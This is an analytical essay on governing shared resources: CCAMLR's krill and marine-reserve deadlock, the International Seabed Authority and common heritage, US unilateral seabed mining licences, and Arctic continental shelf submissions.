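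Even a catch that is small for the whole region can leave penguins short of food, because they can't travel far while feeding their chicks. Suppose a region holds 10 million tonnes of krill, of which 100,000 are within reach of a colony. A fleet that takes 50,000 tonnes there removes only 0.5% of the region's krill but half of the colony's food. Campaigners found that fishing had increased in the Gerlache and Bransfield Straits, which have many predators. CCAMLR's scientific committee advised in 2025 that the trigger level was not precautionary without a rule to spread the catch. It had supported higher limits on the understanding that members would divide them among smaller areas.

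The reply is more convincing, because the convention protects the animals that eat krill as well as the krill. Catching only a small share of the total stock is weak evidence that those animals are safe. So is one season without visible harm, since damage to a colony could take years to show. Russia is right, though, that members have not agreed on how to measure the harm from concentrated fishing, and until they do, each side can keep its own view of the risk.

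### Ten meetings without a new reserve

In 2009 members promised to create a system of marine protected areas across the Southern Ocean. They have created two, the second in 2016 in the Ross Sea. At the October 2025 meeting they considered four more proposals, including one for East Antarctica that 19 members co-authored and one from Argentina and Chile for the Antarctic Peninsula. Russia and China vetoed them, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

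Russia argued that the proposals contained no evidence of a threat from fishing, and wanted to suspend talks on new reserves until members had rewritten the general rules for them. China wanted each reserve to have better baseline data, a complete research plan and an expiry date. Most other members answered that precaution does not require a proven threat. They complained that a reserve has to meet a much higher standard of evidence than a fishery does. More data may not settle this dispute, because it is about the burden of proof.

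Norway and China wanted larger krill catches, and in 2026 both promoted a plan to combine these with the peninsula reserve (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). Chile had already told the 2025 meeting that it would accept a higher limit only if members fully implemented the reserve.

The October 2026 meeting ended without new krill rules and, for the tenth year in a row, without a new reserve. Argentina and Chile pressed their reserve proposal again, with support from Brazil and Uruguay (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China introduced its own proposal, which could be a real change of position, but Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, notes that China was also trying to rewrite the conservation rules in ways that mirrored Russian demands. Key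 members agreed to meet again before the 2027 session to work on the peninsula reserve and the krill rules together, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

### Why members stopped poachers but not the deadlock

Members could fight poaching without waiting for everyone to agree. France could patrol Kerguelen and Chile could close its ports even if Russia objected. Countries with licensed fleets also had a direct interest in stopping poachers, who were taking their fish and reducing their future catches. Once most poachers had stopped flying members' flags, few governments in the commission had much reason to defend them.

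None of this works against a licensed krill boat, which is fishing legally under a member's flag. Only a new rule would move it elsewhere, and that member can veto the rule. Australia told the 2025 meeting that consensus is "about moving together, not a right of veto", but Australia and others used the same power to refuse a higher trigger level. Members' vetoes blocked both a larger krill catch and a rule to spread out the existing one.

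The rules have not kept up with the fleet for the same reason. Members based the trigger level on old catches and expected to replace it with a finer system as the fishery grew. The fishery has grown, and Norway and China are adding vessels, but members still have not adopted the replacement.

If members fail to agree, the mining ban and the trigger level both stay in force. The measure that spread the krill catch had an expiry date, so one failed meeting ended it. China's demand for expiry dates on reserves matters because a reserve with such a date would need every member's consent to continue beyond it.

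## The deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind

The rules for the deep seabed began with a proposal from Malta, which had no means of mining it, whereas countries already working in Antarctica wrote the rules there. On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned a General Assembly committee of a "competitive scramble" for the ocean floor that would be larger than the colonial scramble for Asia and Africa.

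In his speech, printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo said that manganese nodules covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor. These potato-shaped lumps contain nickel, copper and cobalt. He cited a calculation by John Mero, who had written a book on seabed minerals, that the nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use. Mero estimated that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine and process and would yield metal worth $40 to $100. Pardo concluded that commercial mining was imminent.

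He worried even more about weapons. A government that put missiles or tracking devices on an undersea mountain would want to keep other ships out of the water above, and its rivals would hurry to occupy the next mountain. He thought some countries might be tempted to seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" through control of the seabed.

A 1958 convention gave each coastal state the seabed next to its coast down to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far as anyone could exploit it, so the limit would keep moving outwards as machines improved. The Japanese lawyer Shigeru Oda argued that the convention had already divided the whole ocean floor among coastal states. Pardo observed that, on that reading, countries that owned islands such as Clipperton would gain millions of square miles of seabed. He called any hope that poor coastal states would gain from such a division an illusion, since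 a rich country would not leave a valuable deposit alone just because it lay on the wrong side of a theoretical line.

An American congressman had asked "why the rush?" and argued that new rules would deter investment before anyone could mine. Pardo wanted governments to consider international control while they could still choose it.

### A moratorium and a principle

Two years later the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) declared that states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody should recognise a claim there. It passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and almost half of those taking part had declined to support this one. By itself it gave the seabed little protection, but investors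 now had warning that other countries might contest their title to a mine.

In December 1970 the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) called this seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind. UNCLOS turned the principle into treaty law in 1982 and named the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the current rules, in which the principle has four main elements:

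- No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. Other members must not recognise an attempt.
- Mankind as a whole holds the rights to the minerals, and the ISA manages mining on its behalf.
- Members share the financial benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.
- All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes.

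The common heritage rule is stricter than a commons open to all. On the high seas, whoever catches a fish owns it. If the same rule applied to the seabed, the few countries with the right machines could take the nodules without claiming any territory. According to Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, some delegates made this point in 1969 in reply to others who wanted to copy the bans on sovereignty in the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties. Those bans did not by themselves rule out exploitation. UNCLOS closes this gap by extending non-recognition to minerals already brought up, so its members must not accept a miner's title to nodules taken without the ISA's permission.

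Common heritage also differs from joint ownership, in which the owners can usually divide their property or sell their shares. The condominium that the United States proposed for Antarctica in 1948 would have been joint ownership by eight governments. No state has a share of the Area to sell, and under the 1982 text even a future conference on reforming the mining system had to preserve the common heritage principle.

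One objection in the 1969 debates was that the phrase "common heritage of mankind" was too new to have any legal meaning. Bird quotes the reply that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content". That was a fair answer, but it meant that the principle's value would depend entirely on the institutions that states built to apply it.

### One application, two sites

Part XI of UNCLOS puts the International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, in charge of deep-seabed mining. Every party to the convention is automatically a member and has one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly elects a 36-member Council, which makes most of the detailed decisions. Some Council seats are reserved for large importers of the metals found on the seabed, large investors in seabed mining, countries that export the same metals from mines on land, and developing countries with special interests.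 The remaining seats are allocated to balance representation among the world's regions.

Many developing countries had wanted the ISA to do all the mining through its own company, the Enterprise, while industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their firms. Under the compromise, usually called the parallel system, the Enterprise may mine, and so may any state or company that is sponsored by a member state and has a contract with the ISA.

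Suppose a company from an industrial country wants to explore for nodules. It surveys an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, large and rich enough for two mines, and divides it into two parts that it considers equally valuable. It then gives the ISA its data on both. A commission of experts checks the division and recommends which part the company should get. Once the Council agrees, the other part goes into a "site bank" for the Enterprise or developing countries.

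This works like letting one child cut a cake and another choose a piece. Suppose the company reports both parts as worth 8 when one is worth 10 and the other 6. If the ISA cannot tell them apart and picks at random, the company gets 8 on average, the same as from an honest division. If the ISA notices, it can reserve the better part and leave the company with 6. The company therefore gains by cheating only if it can influence which part the ISA picks.

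A German government institute went through this procedure in 2006. It received 74,724 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, and the ISA reserved another 72,744 (International Seabed Authority, 2024). In 2011 companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga obtained parts of the reserved area, and by March 2024, 31,766 square kilometres of it remained in reserve. In total, seven contractors from developing countries have received just over 500,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed.

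The system has therefore given small states access to sites they could hardly have surveyed alone, but it is less clear who benefits. The Nauruan and Tongan contractors are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. A Chinese state company has also taken reserved blocks, some of which another Chinese organisation had contributed. ISA members are still negotiating how to decide who really controls a contractor.

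The data are also sparse. Surveyors took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some reserved areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others, so nobody can be very sure that two sites were equal. For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the ISA lets applicants offer a stake in a future joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a second site, and every applicant for sulphides has chosen to offer the stake.

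### Why industrial states refused the first version

The United States voted against UNCLOS in 1982, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign it. The International Seabed Authority (2022) attributes the convention's rejection mainly to unresolved basic disagreements about Part XI. Industrial states objected chiefly to the terms on which their companies could mine.

One of these terms limited production. Pardo had warned that mining the nodules could ruin countries that depended on metal exports, and the 1982 text protected them with a ceiling on nickel from the seabed. Roughly, seabed miners could supply all the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, and 60 per cent of the growth after that. If demand was 1 million tonnes at the start of those five years, 1.16 million just before the first mine opened and 1.56 million ten years later, the ceiling in that last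 year would be 160,000 tonnes plus 60 per cent of 400,000, or 400,000 tonnes. The ISA would set aside 38,000 tonnes of the ceiling for the Enterprise. The ceiling would help exporters, including some poor ones, but it fitted poorly with the aim of benefiting mankind as a whole, because it would tend to raise the price for everyone who bought nickel.

Industrial states also feared that they would lose control of the rules. Fifteen years after mining began, a conference would review the system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt and ratify changes that would bind the rest. The text protected rights under existing contracts, so companies already at work had less to fear, but their governments could still be bound by rules they had voted against.

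The 1994 Agreement, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, removed or softened most of these terms.

| Subject | 1982 text | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed production | Ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Mining technology | Miners had to offer it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or forms joint ventures |
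| The Enterprise | Member states had to help fund its first mine | No duty to fund a mine, and it starts through joint ventures |
| Reform of the mining system | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest | The Council must approve changes first |

The agreement also changed how the ISA makes decisions. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a majority of the importers, the investors or the exporters can block a decision, as can a majority of the developing countries. The first three groups have only four seats each, so three countries in any one of them can block a decision. On most important matters, the Assembly can send the Council's recommendations back but cannot replace them with its own.

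Developing countries gave up a lot here, but they kept the ban on claims, the reserved sites and the promise to share benefits. In return, the ISA gained members without which it would have had little money and few miners to regulate. As in the unequal version of the two-state game, the terms had to favour the stronger players. The delay in mining probably also made the bargain easier, because nobody yet had profits to give up. Germany, Britain, France and Japan all joined in the 1990s. The United States did not, though the ISA still keeps a place for it. In July 2026 Italy won a Council seat on the understanding that it would give the seat to the United States if that country joined.

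### Exploration without mining

The ISA adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000, sulphides in 2010 and crusts in 2012. It has not finished the rules for commercial mining, the main part still missing from its Mining Code. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that delegates worked through the third version of a consolidated draft in July 2026. They made progress on pilot mining and on preventing monopolies, but did not settle environmental costs, the rights of coastal states or the division of revenue. *Beyond the Mining Code* (Hong, 2026) reports that on 24 July the Council agreed only on a roadmap for the remaining work.

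By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause, because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed and how mining would affect it. Other members complained about the delay. The 1994 Agreement lets a state demand that the Council finish the rules within two years, and Nauru did so in 2021. The Council missed the 2023 deadline, and members disagree about whether it would have to approve a mine before the rules are finished.

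The ISA has 21 exploration contractors. Documents listed by the International Seabed Authority (2026) include nine Council decisions that year on requests to extend contracts, six of them for nodule contracts dating from 2001. Many contractors have spent much less than they planned. They blame the lack of mining rules, but a company that doubted it could make a profit would have reason to say the same.

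Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, so members have no mining revenue to share. They have not agreed on how to share it either, and one delegate warned in July 2026 that mining might earn the ISA "little money". If mining brought in $100 million a year and the ISA's running costs took $30 million, an equal split among 170 members would give each about $410,000. The shares would in fact be smaller, because the ISA must also set aside money for developing countries whose own mines suffer from the competition. The Enterprise, which was supposed to earn money for everyone, has an interim director-general, but members are still discussing its legal status and what it should do.

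Formal equality also has limits. Only 85 member states sent representatives to the July 2026 Assembly, about half of those entitled to attend. Hong argues that the common heritage will mean little in practice if many members have a vote but lack the expertise to judge a mining plan.

### Whether the treaty or poor economics prevented a race

Rabitz counts UNCLOS as a success in creating an international regime, but that regime may not have prevented a race. Pardo expected commercial mining of nodules almost immediately, and almost sixty years later it has not begun. The 1994 Agreement mentions the "prolonged delay". If nodules were never worth mining, companies would have left them alone under any rules.

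The United States provides the best evidence that UNCLOS is not the whole reason for restraint in mining the deep seabed. It never joined the treaty, and since 1980 it has had its own law for licensing seabed mines, but for most of that time companies made little use of the law.

In the two-state game, a frontier's low value deters claims in the same way as the high costs that may once have kept European states out of inland Africa. If the frontier is worth 4 instead of 10, a state that claims it alone gets only 1, less than the 2 it gets when both hold back.

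The treaty may still have affected American companies. Van Dyke and Yuen's *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"* (1982) examined the practical difficulties these companies would face if they mined without the treaty's protection. A seabed mine needs a large investment long before it earns anything, so a disputed title would concern its lenders. That could stop a project with modest expected profits, though probably not one as lucrative as Mero had imagined. Poor economics and doubtful title therefore overlap as explanations, since both lower what a mine is worth to its owner.

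The case that the regime restrained states is stronger for territorial claims. States do not need a profitable mine to claim territory, as the scramble for Africa showed. By 1967 several governments had claimed large areas of ocean floor far from their coasts, and the United States had leased tracts well beyond its territorial waters. Some states were clearly able and willing to extend their reach. Since UNCLOS, no state has openly claimed part of the Area as its territory, and poor mining prospects alone do not explain that.

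But states stopped extending their claims partly because the convention gave them so much. It granted every coastal state rights over the seabed to at least 200 nautical miles from shore, and farther in some places. That area included most of the offshore oil and gas that companies could then reach. Landlocked countries got nothing comparable. UNCLOS barred claims to the rest of the seabed, which was less valuable and easier to give up because nobody was making money there.

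## National seabed mining laws as defection from the common regime

A state outside UNCLOS can license its own companies to mine the nodules that the ISA manages for everyone. In 1980, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, the United States passed a law allowing this. It renewed its efforts to use the law in 2025.

### The first round

According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), Congress meant the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty regulated seabed mining. Under the Act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues licences to explore and permits to mine. Congress disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and treated mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. It also barred mining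 before 1988, which left time for treaty negotiations.

An American licence kept other American companies off a site, but not foreign ones. The Act therefore let the government recognise licences from "reciprocating states" that would recognise American ones in return. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed similar laws between 1980 and 1985. In 1984 these five countries joined the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands in agreeing not to license sites that another of them had already licensed. NOAA issued four exploration licences that year. The commission preparing for the ISA declared the next year that nobody should recognise claims made outside the convention. France and Japan had also signed UNCLOS, so they could still seek sites under either system.

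The national laws gave industrial states an alternative to a treaty they disliked, and this influenced the 1994 Agreement. One clause required the ISA to treat certain early explorers as financially and technically qualified if their governments certified that they had spent at least $30 million, which made it easy for companies with national licences to enter the ISA's system. How much the laws contributed to the larger concessions is less clear. A general turn towards markets, mentioned in the Agreement's preamble, may also explain them. Nobody had mined under a national licence, so the threat to do so was not very convincing. The threat to stay out of the treaty was probably stronger, because the ISA needed the industrial states' money.

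Of the eight governments, only the United States stayed outside UNCLOS, and it kept its law.

### The second round

In March 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold ISA contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, announced that its American subsidiary would apply under the 1980 Act. The news reached ISA delegates near the end of a Council meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, and the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump signed an executive order to promote seabed mining. The company's share price rose 46 per cent that day (Murray, *Deep sea mining in 2026*, 2026).

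The company applied for two exploration licences in July 2025. The rules then required a separate application for a permit to mine. In January 2026 NOAA introduced a combined process for both. The company used it for one of its two areas, which it enlarged from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

| | Area USA-A | Area USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Exploration licence and mining permit | Exploration licence only |
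| Size | 65,000 km² | 122,000 km² |
| Estimated nodules | 619 million tonnes | 1.02 billion tonnes |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Complete, awaiting a decision | Certified, with a lawsuit pending |

The figures for USA-B come from *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. NOAA certifies an application when it is satisfied with the applicant's finances, technology and plans, but a certified applicant does not yet have a licence. For USA-A, NOAA must still publish a draft and a final environmental impact statement after certification, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

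On 30 September 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity and the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi sued NOAA over its first certification. They argue that NOAA broke the 1980 Act by withholding both studies of the project's effects and evidence that the company qualified. The complaint is about American procedure, so a victory would slow the application but not settle whether the United States may license the site.

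The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on the USA-A licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced one by early December. The decision may be only to certify the application, because public comment was open until 19 October and the impact statement was still to come.

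### A contractor in both systems

The United States never joined the treaty, so strictly speaking it cannot defect from it. The charge of defection fits The Metals Company better, because its subsidiaries accepted ISA contracts and its American subsidiary is now asking NOAA for many of the same sites.

In July 2025 the ISA's Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. All 21 replied that they had done nothing that risked a breach. The ISA's expert commission then singled out two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. It asked Nauru Ocean Resources whether it had done anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. Greenpeace told the Council in July 2026 that the company's data had directly informed the American applications.

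Both subsidiaries sued the ISA in June 2026, complaining that it had not explained its criteria or given them a fair chance to respond. These were the first contentious cases to reach the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). On 18 July, the eleven judges unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions. The order, *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (ITLOS, 2026), also notes that an ISA contractor gains "no independent legal title" to the minerals; its right to explore or mine comes only from the common regime.

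Nauru Ocean Resources' contract was due to expire four days later. On 20 July the Council extended it for five years, and many members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. The Council then gave its experts until mid-2027 to explain themselves to the companies. Tonga Offshore Mining's contract expires on 11 January 2027, before the Council's next scheduled session in March.

A simple example shows why a company with an ISA contract would also want an American permit. Suppose a mine under ISA rules would be worth 5 to the company, with a 40 per cent chance that the ISA finishes its rules in time. A mine under an American permit would be worth only 3, because its legal title is doubtful, and would have a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. On average, the ISA route alone is worth 2 and the American route alone is worth 1.5. Having both is worth 2.9, because the company can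 turn to the American route if the ISA rules are not ready. If the ISA responds by cancelling the contract, the company is left with 1.5. With these numbers, the company gains on average by applying in Washington unless the chance of cancellation is above 64 per cent.

Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent", according to Mongabay. However, the inquiry had not found a breach, and the ISA would have had a weak case in Hamburg if it had dropped the company without such a finding. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, points out that the ISA can still suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. It is less clear whether the ISA can hold one subsidiary responsible for what another does. The law normally treats them as separate, but one of the judges, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, wrote that the final judgment could consider whether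 the companies were misusing that separation to evade the treaty. Until then, other contractors can see that this one has suffered little for taking part in both systems.

### The legal argument

The American case begins with the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Before UNCLOS, anyone could use the high seas in any way the law did not forbid, with reasonable regard for other users. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas gives an open-ended list of these freedoms, which includes fishing and laying cables. President Reagan declared in 1983 that seabed mining was still one of these freedoms. On this view, nodules belong to whoever takes them, as fish do.

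Opponents reply that the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Custom forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. More than 170 states now belong to the ISA. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration on the common heritage and signed the 1994 Agreement, but never ratified it. France and Spain told the Council in July 2026 that the ISA's exclusive control puts any unilateral activity outside international law.

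American officials, however, understood the 1970 declaration as a principle whose details a later treaty would supply, not as a ban on mining in the meantime, and the United States had voted against the 1969 moratorium. Many lawyers accept that a state is not bound by a custom it persistently opposed while the custom was forming. Nobody has mined the Area commercially, so there is also little practice to show what custom allows. The custom against claiming seabed as territory is therefore much better established than any custom against taking nodules, and even the 1980 Act respects it.

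The comparison with fishing is flawed because a fishing boat can move if another arrives, while a mining company needs one site to itself for decades. If mining is a freedom open to everyone, a Chinese ship has as much right to the nodules in USA-A as an American one. The argument that permits the mine therefore gives the company no right to exclude foreigners. In the 1980s the reciprocating states provided that right by agreement. Today the ISA contract comes closest to providing it, because ISA members respect the exclusive rights it gives the company. This gives the company a good reason to keep the contract.

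Mathlouthi (2026) argues that the environmental duties in UNCLOS can be separated from its rules on who gets the minerals. Customary duties to prevent pollution and assess a project's effects in advance would then bind the United States even if it has the right to license a mine. Sediment from the mine would drift out of the licensed area, so other states would have grounds to complain about damage without proving that the nodules belonged to mankind.

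### What a disputed title costs

In the two-state game, a claim that others did not recognise lost half its value. A seabed mining claim could lose value in several ways, and a higher cost of capital may matter most. Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 15 a year for 20 years. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, those earnings are worth 147 today. If doubts about title make investors want 14 per cent, the earnings are worth only 99, slightly less than the mine costs to build.

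The Metals Company lost about $320 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $162 million in available funds, so it will probably need a lot of outside money. Its shareholders do not seem to mind the legal risk, since the share price rose more than 800 per cent between January and October 2025. But shareholders can sell within minutes of a bad decision, whereas a bank that finances a mine must rely on the mine's legal title for years.

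Selling the metal could also be difficult. Since UNCLOS members must not recognise the company's title, a refinery in Japan or Germany might face a legal challenge if it bought the nodules, and an insurer would have to consider whether a court there could seize the cargo. Buyers in the United States would avoid much of this risk, but the country has barely any industry for processing nodules. Two other companies plan an American refinery that would initially process 200,000 tonnes a year, a rate at which the nodules in USA-A would take about 3,000 years. The Metals Company has rights to a site for processing nodules in Texas, but its plans depend on government support.

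A government that wants metals for strategic reasons can lend to mining companies, insure them and buy their output when private firms will not. Toothfish poachers had no government backing and depended on markets that could refuse their catch. The United States is a large market itself, so a boycott by every other country would make a mine less valuable but not necessarily worthless. American taxpayers would bear part of the cost, which they might accept more readily for a few mines than for a whole industry.

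### Whether others have followed

Other companies have followed The Metals Company into the American system. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. received a finding of "substantial compliance" for its exploration plans in the Pacific. American Ocean Minerals Corporation has applied for two areas with more than 1.4 billion tonnes of nodules. By October 2026, the areas claimed under American law were comparable in size to those licensed by the ISA, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

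The 1980 Act encourages this rush by giving priority for a site to the first company to file a substantially complete application. This is close to the first-notice rule in the island example. The applications do not show that mining is profitable, any more than early claims in Africa showed that the land was valuable.

Governments have been more cautious. At the July 2026 meeting, ISA members reaffirmed its exclusive mandate over mining in the Area. The United States, attending as a non-member, stressed that it had announced applications but not yet approved any. Several members, including China, Russia and the African Group, objected that applications outside the ISA overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres of the ISA's reserved sites. This overlap gives poorer countries a concrete reason to refuse to recognise mining rights granted outside the ISA.

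Japan has come closest to cooperating with the American programme. In March 2026 the two governments set up a working group on deep-sea minerals, including nodules. But Japan has not yet defected from the common regime, because its rare-earth trials are in its own waters and its nodule company is working in an area licensed by the ISA. If Japan agreed to recognise American permits or buy nodules mined under them, it would begin to restore the 1984 arrangement, and a company's title under an American permit would be worth considerably more.

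## Arctic seabed claims settled by procedure

The ISA's authority begins where national seabed ends, and states are still working out where that is under the Arctic Ocean. Russia, Denmark and Canada each argue that the Lomonosov Ridge, an undersea mountain chain that passes close to the North Pole, belongs to its own continental shelf. They have sent maps and seismic surveys to a United Nations commission rather than trying to hold the ridge by stationing ships above it, because UNCLOS allocates this seabed by coastline and geology, regardless of who gets there first.

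### Rights that nobody has to claim

In law, the continental shelf is the seabed and subsoil that continue a country's land under the sea. Every coastal state's shelf extends out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), or farther where the submerged edge of the continent lies beyond that. Only that state may drill or mine there, or collect animals that live on the bottom. It does not own the water above, and other countries may sail across and lay cables.

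The United Nations' *Continental Shelf* prints Article 77 of the convention, which has the unusual rule that the coastal state's rights "do not depend on occupation, effective or notional", or on any proclamation. Even if the state never drills, nobody else may do so without its consent. This is the opposite of the effective occupation that Huber required on Palmas, and it matches the rule in the island example that no act gives title. A poor country that buys its first drilling rig in thirty years will therefore have the same shelf as if it had bought one now.

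In August 2007 a Russian expedition took two small submarines to the seabed at the North Pole, more than four kilometres down, and planted a titanium flag. Canada's foreign minister responded that this was not the fifteenth century. His Russian counterpart said the aim was to show that Russia's shelf reached the Pole, not to stake a claim. The flag had no legal effect, because Russia's rights to the seabed there depend on whether its shelf extends that far.

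The flag still caused alarm, and in May 2008 ministers from Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States met at Ilulissat in Greenland. In a declaration published by the Norwegian government (2008), they promised the "orderly settlement of any possible overlapping claims" under the law of the sea. The United States agreed although it had not joined UNCLOS. The five also saw no need for a new comprehensive treaty, unsurprisingly, since the existing rules gave them most of the seabed and a new treaty might have given outsiders a say. Exner-Pirot (2012) notes that many others with a stake in the region were less content with the existing framework.

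### How Article 76 draws the line

Article 76 of UNCLOS replaced the moving limit of the 1958 convention with measurements of the seabed. They start from the foot of the continental slope, normally the point at the base of the slope where the gradient changes most. From there a state can find the outer edge of its continental margin in two ways, and use whichever reaches farther at each point:

- It can go up to 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) beyond the foot of the slope.
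- It can go to the last point where the sediment is at least 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the slope.

If the sediment is 1.5 kilometres thick everywhere, the seabed qualifies up to 150 kilometres from the foot of the slope, because 1 per cent of 150 is 1.5. At 160 kilometres the sediment would have to be 1.6 kilometres thick. The state would choose this method here because it reaches 39 kilometres further than the fixed distance.

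Article 76 also limits how far the shelf can extend. Normally it must end either within 350 nautical miles (648 kilometres) of the baseline, which usually follows the low-water line along the coast, or within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep. If the foot of the slope in the example is 550 kilometres from the baseline, the outer edge is at 700 kilometres, past the distance limit. But if the 2,500-metre line is 530 kilometres out, the depth limit is at 715 kilometres, so the state keeps the full 700.

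Ridges need a special rule because they can run across a whole ocean. If a ridge rises above the 2,500-metre line for most of its length, the depth limit extends along it and hardly restricts the state. Article 76 therefore makes the limit depend on the type of ridge.

| Feature | Can it extend the shelf past 200 nautical miles? | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oceanic ridge on the deep ocean floor | No | Does not apply |
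| Submarine ridge | Yes | 350 nautical miles |
| Submarine elevation that is a natural part of the continental margin | Yes | Either limit |

In the example, the shelf would end at 648 kilometres on a submarine ridge and at 700 on a submarine elevation. The difference can be far larger in the Arctic, so the main scientific argument there is about which features are natural parts of a continent.

A state that wants a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles has ten years from joining the convention to send its evidence to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. The convention's members elect the commission's 21 scientific experts for five-year terms. The commission makes recommendations, and the limits a state sets based on them are "final and binding". States already hold the rights to their shelf, but they have a reason to apply because they gain a secure title, which The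 Metals Company cannot get from an American permit.

### Russia's long application

Russia made the first submission to the commission, in December 2001. In June 2002 the commission replied that, on the evidence provided, neither the Lomonosov Ridge nor the neighbouring Alpha-Mendeleev complex counted as a submarine elevation, and it asked Russia to submit again. Russia sent more expeditions, and ArcticToday's *Russia gets approval for the data* describes more than twenty years of work with icebreakers, research ships and submarines under the ice.

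Russia filed a revised submission in August 2015, and a seven-member panel of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf met its delegation 34 times. In its recommendations, the Commission (2023) reversed its view of both features. It described the Lomonosov Ridge as a strip of continent, about 1,500 kilometres long, that split from the edge of Eurasia about 56 million years ago. Seismic surveys showed a continuous layer of sediment from the Siberian shelf onto the ridge. Russia could therefore use the more generous depth limit there.

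The commission rejected Russia's case for the Gakkel Ridge, which runs along the middle of the Eurasian side of the ocean, because the shape of the seabed did not connect the ridge to the continental slope. It also rejected eight of Russia's sediment measurements and left part of the boundary undefined. Russia filed a new submission for that part eight days later, and the commission adopted recommendations on it in August 2023. IBRU's *New Arctic maps reflecting CLCS recommendations on Russian continental shelf*, from Durham University's centre for borders research, calculated that accepting this addition would bring the total to about 1.79 million square kilometres, more than three times the area of mainland France.

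In October 2023 Russia applied again for the Gakkel Ridge, with more geological evidence. The application was still pending in June 2026, when a Russian foreign ministry official said the natural resources minister was expected to attend a panel meeting in July, according to the Russian state media report *Rossiya rabotaet nad prityazaniyami na spornyy khrebet Gakkelya* (Kashevarova, 2026).

Russia's response to the refusals of 2002 and 2023 is better evidence that the procedure restrains states than its acceptance of the 2023 recommendations. Despite its large fleet of icebreakers, Russia went back for more data both times it was told that its case was too weak, the second time during its war in Ukraine. The Belfer Center's *Russia's Arctic Shelf Bid* calls the acceptance an important positive signal at a time of political disturbance, but Russia had little reason to reject recommendations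 that gave it most of what it wanted.

### Three submissions for one ridge

The Lomonosov Ridge runs from Siberia to the waters off Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island. Denmark filed a submission for the seabed north of Greenland in December 2014, and Canada filed one for the Arctic Ocean in May 2019. Russia, Denmark and Canada could all be right about the geology, because a ridge can be joined to a continent at both ends. The commission would then confirm that the same seabed qualifies as part of three different shelves. The commission judges whether a claim is valid but does not award the seabed to anyone, as War on the Rocks' *Russia's Gains in the Great Arctic Race* explains. Reuters' *GREENLAND* (2008) therefore overstated the Ilulissat promise when it reported that the five states would let the United Nations rule on conflicting claims.

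Under Article 83, neighbours have to divide any overlap by agreement. They must seek an equitable solution and meanwhile do nothing that would jeopardise one. If talks fail, the convention provides for courts and other procedures, but Russia and Canada have opted out of binding judgments on sea boundaries.

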